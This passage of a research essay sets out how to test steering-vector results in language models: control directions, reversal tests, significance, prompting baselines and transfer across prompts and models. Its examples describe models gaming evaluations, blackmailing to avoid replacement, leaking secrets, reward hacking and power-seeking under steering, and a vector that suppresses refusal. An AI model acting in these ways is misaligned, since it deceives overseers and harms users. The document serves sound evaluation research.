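Subtracting the Testing vs. Conversation vector reduced talk of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, in which one model probes another across many scenarios. The steered model misbehaved more than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but less than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from the model cooperating with human misuse and harmful system prompts. The other three evaluation vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

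Anthropic offers two possible interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than it appears in the audits. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. In that case, the model would also wonder this with real users, and steering would remove a safeguard that is present in deployment.

A third possibility is that the vector affects refusal in some other way. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports steering another model towards deployment on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The share of answers that mentioned a test fell from 0.140 to 0.110, and the refusal rate fell from 0.310 to 0.231, a slightly larger relative drop. Changing selected neurons instead reduced mentions of tests far more at a similar refusal rate, so steering seems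 to have lowered refusal partly by means other than reducing those mentions. The finding comes from a different model, but it makes the rise in cooperation with misuse harder to attribute to evaluation awareness alone.

In three further tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), misalignment stayed near zero under every vector. This is reassuring only to the extent that the steering worked. Anthropic checked this on the blackmail test with a second model trained to interpret activations, and found that the steered model had almost stopped mentioning tests but often still showed signs of recognising one. The near-zero blackmail rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model would resort to blackmail if it believed the situation was real.

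### The book on the shelf

In 2026, the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, a large Chinese model with public weights. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post, the team used Anthropic's contrasts and steered at all layers. They tested the blackmail scenario, in which a model working as an office assistant can use a compromising secret to avoid being replaced. They also checked scores in mathematics and tool use to make sure steering had not simply broken the model.

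One of their controls was a vector built from two sentences about a woman placing a book, one on the bottom shelf and one on the top. It changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector built from Hua and colleagues' prompts. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf. When steered towards the top shelf, it often remarked that it was in an evaluation, and it did not blackmail anyone.

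No one had a reason to expect this effect, and it is still unexplained. The contrast may be less neutral than it looks, since "top shelf" and "bottom shelf" also mean fine and cheap in English. Or subtracting any two sentences may leave some component that happens to matter in this scenario, and steering at every layer may add up many small effects. Testing other objects and positions could distinguish these explanations. For example, if contrasting "left shelf" with "right shelf" had the same effect, the idiom would not be the reason.

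Blackmail did not always rise or fall steadily with the strength of the evaluation vectors. A vector could make the model mention tests less often and also make it less likely to misbehave in the runs where it didn't mention them, which is the opposite of what evaluation gaming predicts. The team also tried two vectors meant to change what the model thought the test was for, rather than whether it thought it was being tested. In preliminary results, these were at least as effective.

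The AISI researchers still think that Anthropic's experiments are probably detecting real evaluation gaming, but they want more work done before anyone relies on the results, and they urge caution about safety claims based on steering. That seems right, because their test does not contradict the main finding for Claude Opus 4.6. That finding came from audits rather than the blackmail scenario, and in those audits the controls had much less effect than the vector that stood out. Opus 4.6 almost never blackmailed under any condition, so the blackmail scenario could not have shown whether unrelated vectors are harmless, whereas GLM-5 blackmailed often enough for a control to matter.

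The replication does undermine the assumption that a few unrelated vectors will have no effect. Smith concludes that laboratories should rely less on such vectors as a baseline, but the result is a reason to use more of them and report the effect of each. A control that changes blackmail as much as the intended vector is useful because it shows how large an effect can be without any connection to the concept.

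### Reversing the vector

Subtracting a vector instead of adding it should reverse the effect. If both directions change the outcome in the same way, the push is probably disrupting the model. With $m(\alpha)$ for the average outcome at strength $\alpha$, the two parts are easy to separate:

$$D = \frac{m(\alpha) - m(-\alpha)}{2} \qquad S = \frac{m(\alpha) + m(-\alpha)}{2} - m(0)$$

$D$ is the part that changes sign with the vector, and $S$ is the part that stays the same. The results of Panickssery and colleagues for Llama 2 13B Chat show why both are worth calculating:

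| Behaviour | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | $D$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

The corrigibility effect depends mostly on the direction of the vector. For sycophancy, comparing steering at −1 with steering at 1, without including the unsteered model, would have made steering look slightly successful, though the changes may be due to chance.

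A large $D$ is necessary for a claim of control, but it isn't enough. For small pushes, the approximation given earlier changes sign with $v$ for any vector that overlaps with the gradient, whatever the vector is called. The book vector, for example, passed the reversal test perfectly.

Reversing a vector does not always reverse its meaning. In a 2026 experiment, researchers steered Qwen3.6 27B with a vector that contrasted answers graded by a script with answers graded by a person. They also built a vector that contrasted a human grader with no mention of grading. Steering towards the human grader made the model behave better in scenarios that tempt it to do harm. Steering the same distance the other way did not make it behave worse, perhaps because "a person will grade this" has no coherent opposite.

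### One contrast, two differences

In the same experiment, the researchers built the script-against-person vector from 270 pairs of prompts and added it at a single layer. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to let someone die in one scenario and to leak company secrets in another, and it made the model's answers to personality questions more Machiavellian. Steering towards the person made it behave better in both scenarios. In a text adventure game, however, steering towards the script increased killing but reduced deceit. The researchers took the results as evidence that a model can adopt different characters in different contexts, including a worse one when a script grades it.

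Other researchers asked whether the book-and-shelf contrast, or one between anxious and relaxed, would have the same effect. The team agreed that they needed such baselines. One reader noticed that scripts check whether an answer is correct, while people rate how good it is, so the contrast changed both the grader and the grading criterion.

The reader wrote prompts for all four combinations, a machine (M) or human (H) grader who rewards correctness (C) or quality (Q), and computed one direction for each difference:

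$$v_{\text{who}} = \frac{(MC - HC) + (MQ - HQ)}{2} \qquad v_{\text{what}} = \frac{(MC - MQ) + (HC - HQ)}{2}$$

The two directions sum to $MC - HQ$, which recreates the original contrast. The reader then removed each direction's overlap with the other and steered with what was left, and also with one random vector of the same length. Each cell below gives the results at strengths −0.3 and 0.3, in that order. The reward-hacking gap measures how much higher answers score under a flawed grading rule than their real quality justifies.

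| Vector | Murder rate | Leaking rate | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14, 0.84 | 0.34, 0.92 | 5, 32 |
| Who grades | 0.32, 0.74 | 0.82, 0.90 | 8, 30 |
| What the grader rewards | 0.22, 0.92 | 0.38, 0.92 | 11, 16 |
| Random | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.94, 0.48 | 17, 14 |

The direction for what the grader rewards reproduced nearly all of the effect on murder and leaking. The direction for who grades accounted for most of the reward-hacking gap and hardly affected leaking. The "who grades" direction also raised the model's power-seeking score from 19 to 42, while the "what the grader rewards" direction lowered it to 13. "Steering towards automated grading" therefore combined two effects. Separating them required a contrast that changed one thing at a time, which neither a random vector nor a vector for a book on a shelf could provide.

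The random vector also had a large effect on leaking, with a rate of 0.94 in one direction and 0.48 in the other. The rates are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 runs each, and a difference of 0.46 is far too large to be chance in samples of that size. At the lower strength of 0.1, the original vector raised leaking by 0.16 from the negative to the positive side, and the random vector lowered it by the same amount. The original vector had a much larger effect on murder than the random one (0.34 against 0.06). The murder result looks reliable, but the leaking result needs more controls, because one random vector isn't enough to show how unusual an effect is.

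### How many control directions are enough?

Suppose a researcher tests one intended vector and $n$ control directions, and $b$ of the controls do at least as much as the intended vector. If the intended vector were just another draw from the same pool, every place in the ranking would be equally likely. The p-value, which is the probability of ranking at least this high by chance, is then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{n + 1}$$

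With six controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, or about 0.14. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 controls, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. In both cases, the intended vector must outperform every control. Testing each control on more prompts doesn't lower the smallest possible p-value.

Ranking ignores how far ahead the intended vector is. If the control effects are roughly normally distributed, the researcher can use their mean and standard deviation instead. With $n$ controls, the intended vector's effect must then lie at least $t\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$ standard deviations from the control mean, where $t$ is the two-sided 5% value of Student's t distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom.

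| Controls, all beaten | Smallest p-value by ranking | Standard deviations needed for p < 0.05 | Share of such directions that could still match the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 5.0 | up to 63% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 2.8 | up to 39% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.4 | up to 26% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 2.2 | up to 15% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 2.0 | up to 3% |

The last column is a 95% upper limit. If 39% of all unrelated directions matched the effect, a random sample of six would include none of them about one time in twenty. A researcher needs 59 controls to bring the limit below 5%.

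*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, for example, tested six random directions. On deception by omission, the unsteered model scored 49.7. At strength −1, the random directions gave 44.7 to 59.9 and one deception vector gave 17.4. The range of six normal draws averages 2.53 standard deviations, so the standard deviation here is about 6 points. The vector's score is 35 points from the middle of the random range, or nearly 6 standard deviations, well beyond the 2.8 needed. On fabrication, the same vector gave 1.3 and the random directions gave 4.1 to 10.5, a distance of only about 2.4 standard deviations. Both results have a p-value of 0.14 by ranking, but by distance only the omission effect is clearly unusual yet.

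Assuming a normal distribution is optimistic. If most unrelated vectors have no effect and a few have large ones, as the book vector suggests, a handful of controls will often miss the strong ones and make the spread look too small. For a claim that matters, 19 controls is a sensible minimum, and they should include unrelated contrasts as well as random directions. When compute limits the number of runs, it is usually better to test more directions with fewer runs each.

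Researchers also need more controls when they try several intended vectors and one stands out. If Anthropic's four evaluation vectors and $n$ controls were all interchangeable, the most effective vector would be an evaluation vector with probability $4/(4 + n)$. That is 44% with five controls, and reducing it to 5% takes 76. This calculation probably understates the evidence from Claude Opus 4.6, because it considers only which vector ranks first, and Testing vs. Conversation had a much larger effect than the controls. But the confidence intervals in the system card are for average scores across transcripts, so they don't show how much the result would vary with another choice of unrelated sentences.

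Controls should also be searched as thoroughly as the intended vector. If a researcher tries the intended vector at ten layers and reports the best result, they should do the same for each control.

### A plain prompt

For anyone who only wants the behaviour, prompting is the most important comparison. *AXBENCH* (2025) compared steering methods with prompting and finetuning on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. It took its concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features and used a judge model to grade long answers. Prompting beat every steering method, and steering with sparse autoencoder features did badly. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, later in 2025) narrowed the gap with RePS, a method that trains a vector to bring out a concept when added and suppress it when reversed. On Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS did better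 than earlier steering methods, though prompting generally stayed ahead. When used to suppress a concept, RePS also withstood adversarial prompts that overcame an instruction in the prompt.

A steering vector can have a much larger effect than any of a hundred controls and still be worse than a prompt at making a model write about bridges. But a paper that recommends steering as a practical tool has to show that steering does something a prompt can't, such as keep working when a user tries to override it.

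When steering is compared with prompting, the prompt needs to be chosen as carefully as the vector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests a model trained to produce a marker tied to evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker on every dataset. A line about deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering vectors did not perform as well as prompts, but comparing them with only the deployment line would have made prompting look much weaker than it was.

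Sometimes removing words from the prompt is enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking, from the system prompt eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models. Developers still have a reason to steer, because a model that suspects it is being tested may not believe a prompt that says it isn't. But they can also run the same audit with such a prompt, and if misuse rises under both the prompt and the vector, a quirk of the vector is a much less likely explanation.

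## Testing across prompts

A vector that outperforms its controls on one set of questions may fail on another. New prompts can differ from the old ones in several ways, and a vector can keep working after one kind of change but not another. For instance, the sycophancy vector in the rewritten claim might work on 500 more factual questions but stop working when a developer changes the system prompt, the instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message.

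| What changes | How to sample | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of the same kind | Draw several hundred questions at random from the same source, none of them used to build or tune the vector | The average effect shrinks, or many inputs move the wrong way |
| Wording or system prompt | Put the same questions into many templates, and add instructions that favour or oppose the behaviour | The effect depends on the template, or fades when the prompt opposes it |
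| Task | Take prompts from the work the vector is meant for, written by someone else | The behaviour disappears, or the model stops doing the task |
| Extraction prompts | Rebuild the vector from examples written in another way | The rebuilt vector has a smaller or different effect |

The test of extraction prompts changes the vector and keeps the test questions fixed. The other tests do the reverse.

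### New inputs of the same kind

Before 2024, steering papers mostly reported averages over a test set. Tan and colleagues studied how much the effect varies from one question to the next. For each of 40 datasets, they used 40% of the questions to build a steering vector, 10% to choose the layer and the remaining 50% for testing, which was 500 questions in most datasets. They then fitted a separate slope of logit difference against steering strength for each test question.

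In every dataset the slopes varied widely, and some were negative. On the most steerable datasets, such as one about corrigibility, the slopes formed a single cluster around a high median. On less steerable ones they often formed two clusters, as they did for questions about whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. Sometimes one cluster lay below zero, and on several datasets nearly half the questions were anti-steerable.

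A share near one half is ambiguous. A vector with no systematic effect would also raise the logit difference on about half the questions and lower it on the rest. If the slopes are roughly normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{anti-steerable share} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 3% means that the average slope is 1.9 standard deviations above zero, a share of one third means 0.43, and a share of one half means no average effect. Two separate clusters are a different problem, because the vector then has a consistent effect on each group of questions, and for one group it is the wrong effect.

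Part of the spread came from the form of the answer. Besides the bias towards particular letters, Tan and colleagues found that models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". The letter and the Yes/No wording explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained on others.

Panickssery and colleagues used 50 test questions, too few to measure the anti-steerable share precisely. With 50 questions, an observed share of 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 54%, compared with 36% to 44% for 500 questions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) has a good sampling plan, which covers held-out prompts of the original kind, prompts on new topics and prompts in new genres. But it has only 50 prompts. An even split would leave about 17 per condition, too few to distinguish a failure rate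 of 20% from one of 40%.

Increasing the steering strength doesn't solve the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logit difference, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. The paper calls that quarter of prompts anti-steerable, though many may not respond at all, so its figure isn't comparable with shares that count only prompts that moved in the wrong direction.

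Sometimes even the average effect has the wrong sign. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors built from 20 contrastive pairs on 100 held-out prompts, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The vectors meant to make the models disagree honestly with misconceptions had the opposite effect on average in all three. The measure was crude (the probability of opening words such as "Actually"), and the only average the paper reports in full is small, at −0.028. But the vectors also reduced honesty in written answers. An ordinary table of averages would at least reveal this kind of failure.

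### A positive average with 200 failures

Suppose a researcher tests two vectors, R and T, on 500 questions. Each dot below stands for 50 questions with similar slopes.

| Slope on the question | Vector R | Vector T |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to −1 | | ● |
| −1 to −0.5 | | ●● |
| −0.5 to 0 | | ● |
| 0 to 0.5 | ●●● | |
| 0.5 to 1 | ●●●●●●● | ● |
| 1 to 1.5 | | ●● |
| 1.5 to 2 | | ●● |
| 2 to 2.5 | | ● |

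The ten slopes behind the dots for R are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. For T they are −1.2, −0.9, −0.7, −0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.2. Both sets average 0.6. The 95% interval for T runs from 0.49 to 0.71, so its average effect would pass any standard significance test, yet T moves 200 of the 500 questions (40%) the wrong way. Testing more questions would narrow the interval but would not change that share.

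A strength-response curve of the averages can't distinguish the vectors either, since both give a line with a slope of 0.6. A histogram of the slopes, with one value per question and a line at zero, does distinguish them. A box plot would show that T's slopes extend below zero but hide the gap between the two clusters. Tan and colleagues plot the slopes for each dataset in this way, next to the anti-steerable share.

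Colouring the histogram by answer format often helps explain why a vector fails on some questions. Suppose that "No" is the answer that shows the behaviour on exactly the 200 questions where T fails. T then mostly pushes the model towards "Yes", and its average slope depends on the mix of questions. The slopes average 1.53 on questions where "Yes" shows the behaviour and −0.8 on those where "No" does. An even mix would give an average of 0.37 and a set with 80% "No" questions would give −0.33, so two careful teams could publish opposite signs for the same vector.

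A model's free-text answers vary from run to run, so a steered answer may score below an unsteered one by chance. This noise widens the histogram and pushes the share of prompts that appear anti-steerable towards one half. Averaging several answers per prompt, both with and without steering, reduces the noise.

### New wording and system prompts

When the effect differs between wordings, adding questions in a single wording soon stops helping. Suppose the standard deviation of the effect is 0.3 between wordings and 1.2 between questions. With 500 questions in one wording, the standard error of the average is

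$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{1} + \frac{1.2^2}{500}} \approx 0.30$$

Spreading the same 500 questions over ten wordings, 50 to each, reduces it to 0.11 at no extra cost.

Tan and colleagues changed the prompts by adding an instruction for or against the behaviour. For a dataset on whether the model thinks humans are watching it, the instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans" or its opposite. In two of their four tests, they built the steering vector from ordinary prompts and tested it with the instruction in the user's message. In the other two, they built it under a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and tested it with a user instruction that did the opposite. They rescaled the vectors to a common length so that none would seem more effective just because it was longer.

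Where steering worked well on a dataset under the original prompts, it mostly worked well under the changed ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.89 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. This is evidence in favour of steering, and Tan and colleagues conclude that vectors often generalise well when they work at all. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would have been 1 even if every slope had halved. The slopes did fall on average, more so in Qwen, and some datasets were far from the general trend.

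A smaller slope under a new prompt can mean that the vector transfers badly, or that the new prompt makes the model hard to steer with any vector. Tan and colleagues separate the two with relative steerability, which compares the transferred vector with one built in the new setting:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

Here $s(v_A, D_B)$ is the slope on prompts $D_B$ for a vector built from prompts $D_A$. Suppose a vector has a slope of 1.2 on the original prompts and 0.6 under an opposing instruction. If a vector built under that instruction also has a slope of 0.6 there, relative steerability is 1 and the transfer was perfect. If the new vector's slope is 1.2, relative steerability is 0.5 and the original vector produced only half the available effect. The ratio is unstable when the denominator is small, so they left out cases where the denominator was below 0.25.

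*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a cue planted in the prompt. In Qwen 3.5 9B, steering worked consistently on only one dataset, the science questions of GPQA, but vectors built from any of the datasets worked there. The dataset a vector was applied to therefore mattered more than the one it was built from. Without comparing vectors from different datasets, a researcher who saw a GPQA vector fail elsewhere could easily have blamed the vector.

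Relative steerability also tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. The rank correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but the pattern is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

The most favourable evidence on prompt wording comes from *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), which tests function vectors. A function vector makes a model carry out a small task, such as giving the antonym of a word, and is computed as the difference between activations with and without worked examples in the prompt. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =" for antonyms. Testing the vector from each template on the other seven gave 56 ordered pairs per task, or 4,032 across all tasks and six models.

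A vector that worked on its own template usually worked on the others. On the best tasks, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points. For plurals in the two Gemma 2 9B models, accuracy went from at least 99.8% to at least 99.4%. The largest drop in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was 17.6 points, for translation from English to Spanish, and most of it came from a few templates that produced weak vectors.

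These figures are the best over all layers and strengths tried, so they overstate how well a typical setting works. The test was also easier than Tan and colleagues', in which the instructions could oppose the vector. Here every template names or describes the task, so the vector helps the model do what the prompt already asks. Together the two studies suggest that rewording a prompt does little to weaken the effect of a vector that works, and that changing what the model tends to do without steering weakens it more.

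### New tasks

Researchers often build a steering vector from short questions and then recommend it for longer work. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested whether such vectors carry over to longer work, using 36 writing-style traits in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from answers to questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and tuned its layer and strength on similar questions. They then applied it while the model wrote summaries and emails from source documents in an existing benchmark.

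Even on the original kind of question, some traits barely appeared or made the text incoherent. Traits that shape the whole answer, such as bullet points or a formal tone, were among the best in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the worst. Many scores changed a lot on the new tasks. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred poorly in both models, but tweet style became stronger in both. More traits weakened in summaries than in emails. A real writing task may also need several traits at once, and when four vectors were used together, most ways of combining them produced the traits only faintly or not at all.

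The study doesn't show how much of the change came from the task, because the judge changed too. GPT-4.1 mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Tuning may also have contributed. Subbiah and colleagues tried combinations of layer and strength on only five questions each and kept the best one, so some of the best scores were probably lucky and would have fallen on any new prompts. Likewise, a trait with an unlucky low score would tend to rise. Tweet style, which rose in both models, had been among the ten weakest traits in both. Scoring every text with both judges and retesting the tuned vectors on new short questions would separate these explanations.

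*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) reports better results for summaries. Steering controlled topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability on three datasets, but high strengths consistently caused repetition and invented facts. Prompting alone did not degrade the summaries but gave weaker control, and combining a prompt with moderate steering worked best. Steering may have worked better here than it did for rhyme because these four attributes are mostly properties of a whole text.

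How well steering works depends heavily on the behaviour, even before testing whether the effect transfers to other prompts. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with a plain instruction to play the part. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
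|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge that a role requires. This is plausible, but they used one model and steered only at layer 15, so another layer might work better for roles. A behaviour's label is also a poor guide to whether steering will work. Bas and Novak found that steering towards capital letters often did worse than a prompt, whereas Subbiah and colleagues, who also used a Llama 3.1 8B model, found that emphasis in capitals was among the most steerable traits. Capitals for emphasis are needed only occasionally rather than throughout the text, and only Bas and Novak compared steering with a prompt.

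In their tests, steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question, while prompted answers averaged 78.6 and 82.4 in the two models they prompted. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. A steered answer can therefore show the trait clearly without addressing the question. A test on a new task should also score whether the model did the task, because a judge that scores only the trait will count such an answer as a success.

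Some steering vectors work on inputs unlike those used to build them, while others don't. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) used only Hindi and Arabic to build vectors that switch a model between the Latin alphabet and a language's own script, and these vectors also worked for other writing systems. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), vectors trained directly on a task did as well as some models finetuned on another model's outputs when the inputs were similar to the training data. But on a counting task with counts from 11 to 15, outside the training range, a finetuned model got 11.1% right and the vector got none.

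### New extraction prompts

Someone replicating a steering result from its description will seldom write the same contrasting examples as the original team. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of prompt matters. They varied three components of the extraction prompt: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Using one, two or all three gives seven types of prompt. For each type, they built Llama 2 7B Chat vectors for 36 of the multiple-choice datasets, with 250 examples per vector, and tested every vector on the same 500 plain questions per dataset.

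All seven prompt types raised the logit difference on average, and none was clearly best. But steering at strength 1 lowered it for 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the prompt type. This share varied far more with the behaviour being steered, from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six least steerable datasets, steering lowered the logit difference for about half the questions, and for some prompt types even the average effect was negative.

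The vectors differed a lot. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, and for vectors from different prompt types it ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A low similarity to the published vector therefore doesn't mean the replication failed. A replication should match the published effects, preferably question by question. Suppose two vectors each fail on 35% of questions. If they fail on the same ones, something about those questions makes steering difficult. If their failures are independent, both will fail on only about 12% of questions, and the choice of examples matters more than the averages suggest.

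A replication also needs to match the number of examples used to build the vector. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples varied so much that the variation hid differences between prompt types. With 200 to 500 examples, different random samples gave almost the same vector, with a similarity above 0.99. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples also worked at higher strengths. For a vegan persona, vectors from few examples peaked at low strengths, while vectors from more examples kept improving as the strength rose. Using fewer examples could therefore be enough to make a replication fail at the published strength.

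Yet a single example is sometimes enough, as Turner and colleagues showed with their one-pair vectors. In *One-Shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-Relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) trained the vector instead of subtracting activations, adjusting it step by step until it produced the desired output on one example. A vector trained this way to suppress refusal led a model to comply with 96.9% of the requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

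That is strong evidence that a vector can generalise from one example, but it doesn't show how often a randomly chosen example would do as well. Someone replicating the result should draw 20 examples at random, train a vector on each, test all the vectors on the same held-out prompts and report every result. If 18 of the 20 work, the method is reliable for that behaviour. If only 3 work, the published vector may still be useful, but the claim should be limited to that vector.

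## Testing across models

Researchers usually can't move a steering vector from one model to another. Llama 2 7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers and Qwen 1.5 14B with 5,120, so a vector from the first doesn't fit the second. Even at equal width, the numbers have different meanings in unrelated models. To replicate an effect in a new model, researchers therefore compute a new vector with the same method and contrast, then test it on the same questions. Some of the method's settings also need new values, because reusing the old ones can hide a real effect. However, searching too freely for new values can make an effect appear to replicate when it doesn't.

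### Layer, strength and chat template

Tan and colleagues tested every layer of their two models on validation questions and chose layer 13 of 32 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 of 40 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. These layers are 41% and 53% of the way through the models. If the researchers had also used layer 13 for Qwen, only a third of the way through, they might have blamed a weak result on the model rather than the choice of layer.

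Within each model, roughly the same layer worked best for most of the datasets, so one choice per model was enough. One layer may not suit every behaviour, though. *CogBias* (2026) reports that steering reduced cognitive biases by 26% to 32% in tests on three models. Biases of judgment and information processing needed strong steering at early layers, while social biases and biases in how the model responds needed only weak steering at middle layers.

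The same strength can also mean a different push in another model. What matters is the length of the added vector relative to the activations at that layer:

$$r = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert v \rVert}{\text{average } \lVert h \rVert}$$

A vector of length 5 at strength 2 adds a push of length 10. If the activations have an average length of 50, $r$ is 0.2, but if they have an average length of 200, it is only 0.05. In feature steering, the directions also differ in length between sparse autoencoders. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the directions it examined in Llama Scope, made for Llama 3.1, range in length from 0.87 to 2.14, whereas every direction in Google's Gemma Scope has a length of exactly 1. Multiplying a direction by 10 therefore gives a push of length 10 in Gemma and anywhere from 8.7 to 21.4 in Llama.

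A chat template is the fixed text and markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Each developer has its own, so "the last token of the prompt" may be a word in one model and a marker in another. Even one model can have two templates. Qwen3 8B, for example, has a setting that controls whether it reasons before answering. Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* reports that directions computed just before the output in one mode did not carry over to the other, although the weights were identical. A replicator should use the developer's official template and publish it with the results.

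### Copying settings and searching for new ones

Suppose a replicator tries 20 combinations of layer and strength on the same 50 questions, and steering truly succeeds 80% of the time with each combination. Each measured success rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. If the 20 results varied independently, the best would average about 91%, overstating the true rate by about 11 points. In practice the overstatement is smaller because the results share the same questions and rise and fall together, but it grows with every combination added. Comparing the two models is also unfair if the new model gets 20 attempts and the original model had one.

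Searching for a layer and strength also changes the claim being tested, from "this vector works at layer 13 and strength 1" to "this vector works at some layer and strength", which is much easier to satisfy. Testing both claims is more informative than testing either alone.

| Copied settings | Settings found by search | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | The effect carries over along with its settings |
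| Fail | Work | The recipe carries over but needs a search in each model |
| Fail | Fail | The effect is absent, or lies outside the range searched |
| Work | Fail | The search was too noisy, or the code has a bug |

A setting copied to another model should keep the same relative depth and the same $r$, rather than the same layer number and the same $\alpha$. The search for settings should use questions that are not in the final test, and it should try the same number of combinations in every model, including the original. Control directions should get the same search.

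### Relatives are not independent

Models often share training data, design or even weights.

| Pair | What they share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes in one series | Developer, design and most training data | Llama 2 7B and 70B |
| Base and chat versions | Starting weights | Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version |
| Successive generations | Developer and much of the design | Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 |
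| A model retrained on another's output | Weights from one model, training text from the other | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, made from Llama and DeepSeek's R1 |

If a study tests $n$ models in groups of $k$ relatives, and the effects in two relatives have a correlation of $\rho$, the study is worth about as much as this number of unrelated models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If results from models in one family have a correlation of 0.6, which is only a guess, five such models count as about 1.5 independent models. Five models from five developers would count as closer to five. Even if an effect appears in all of five unrelated models, it could still fail in up to 45% of such models, using a 95% upper limit. With two models, the limit is 78%.

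Testing one model from each of at least five developers is the best way to support a broad claim. Models from the same family are useful for narrower questions, such as whether size or chat training changes the effect. But success in one model doesn't guarantee success in another from the same family, as Harabor and colleagues found with backdoors.

### Function vectors and task vectors in 36 models

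*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models, far more than the original papers used. The models have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and come from 14 families. Only about eight developers made them, since several of the families are generations of Meta's Llama, but they are still much more varied than two sizes of Llama 2.

Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, capture a task from worked examples and apply it to a prompt that contains none.

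Da Silva and colleagues built function vectors with the original method, not the simple subtraction that Nadaf used. The original method uses attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. The researcher averages each head's output over prompts with ten examples, then substitutes that average for the head's output on prompts with scrambled examples. They rank the heads by how well this restores the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the top heads' averages, and the researcher adds it to the activations at one layer.

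A task vector is simpler. It is the entire activation at one layer, taken from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the new prompt's activation instead of being added to it.

The tests covered 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. The table shows the share of model-task pairs that reached each listed fraction of five-shot accuracy, which is the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

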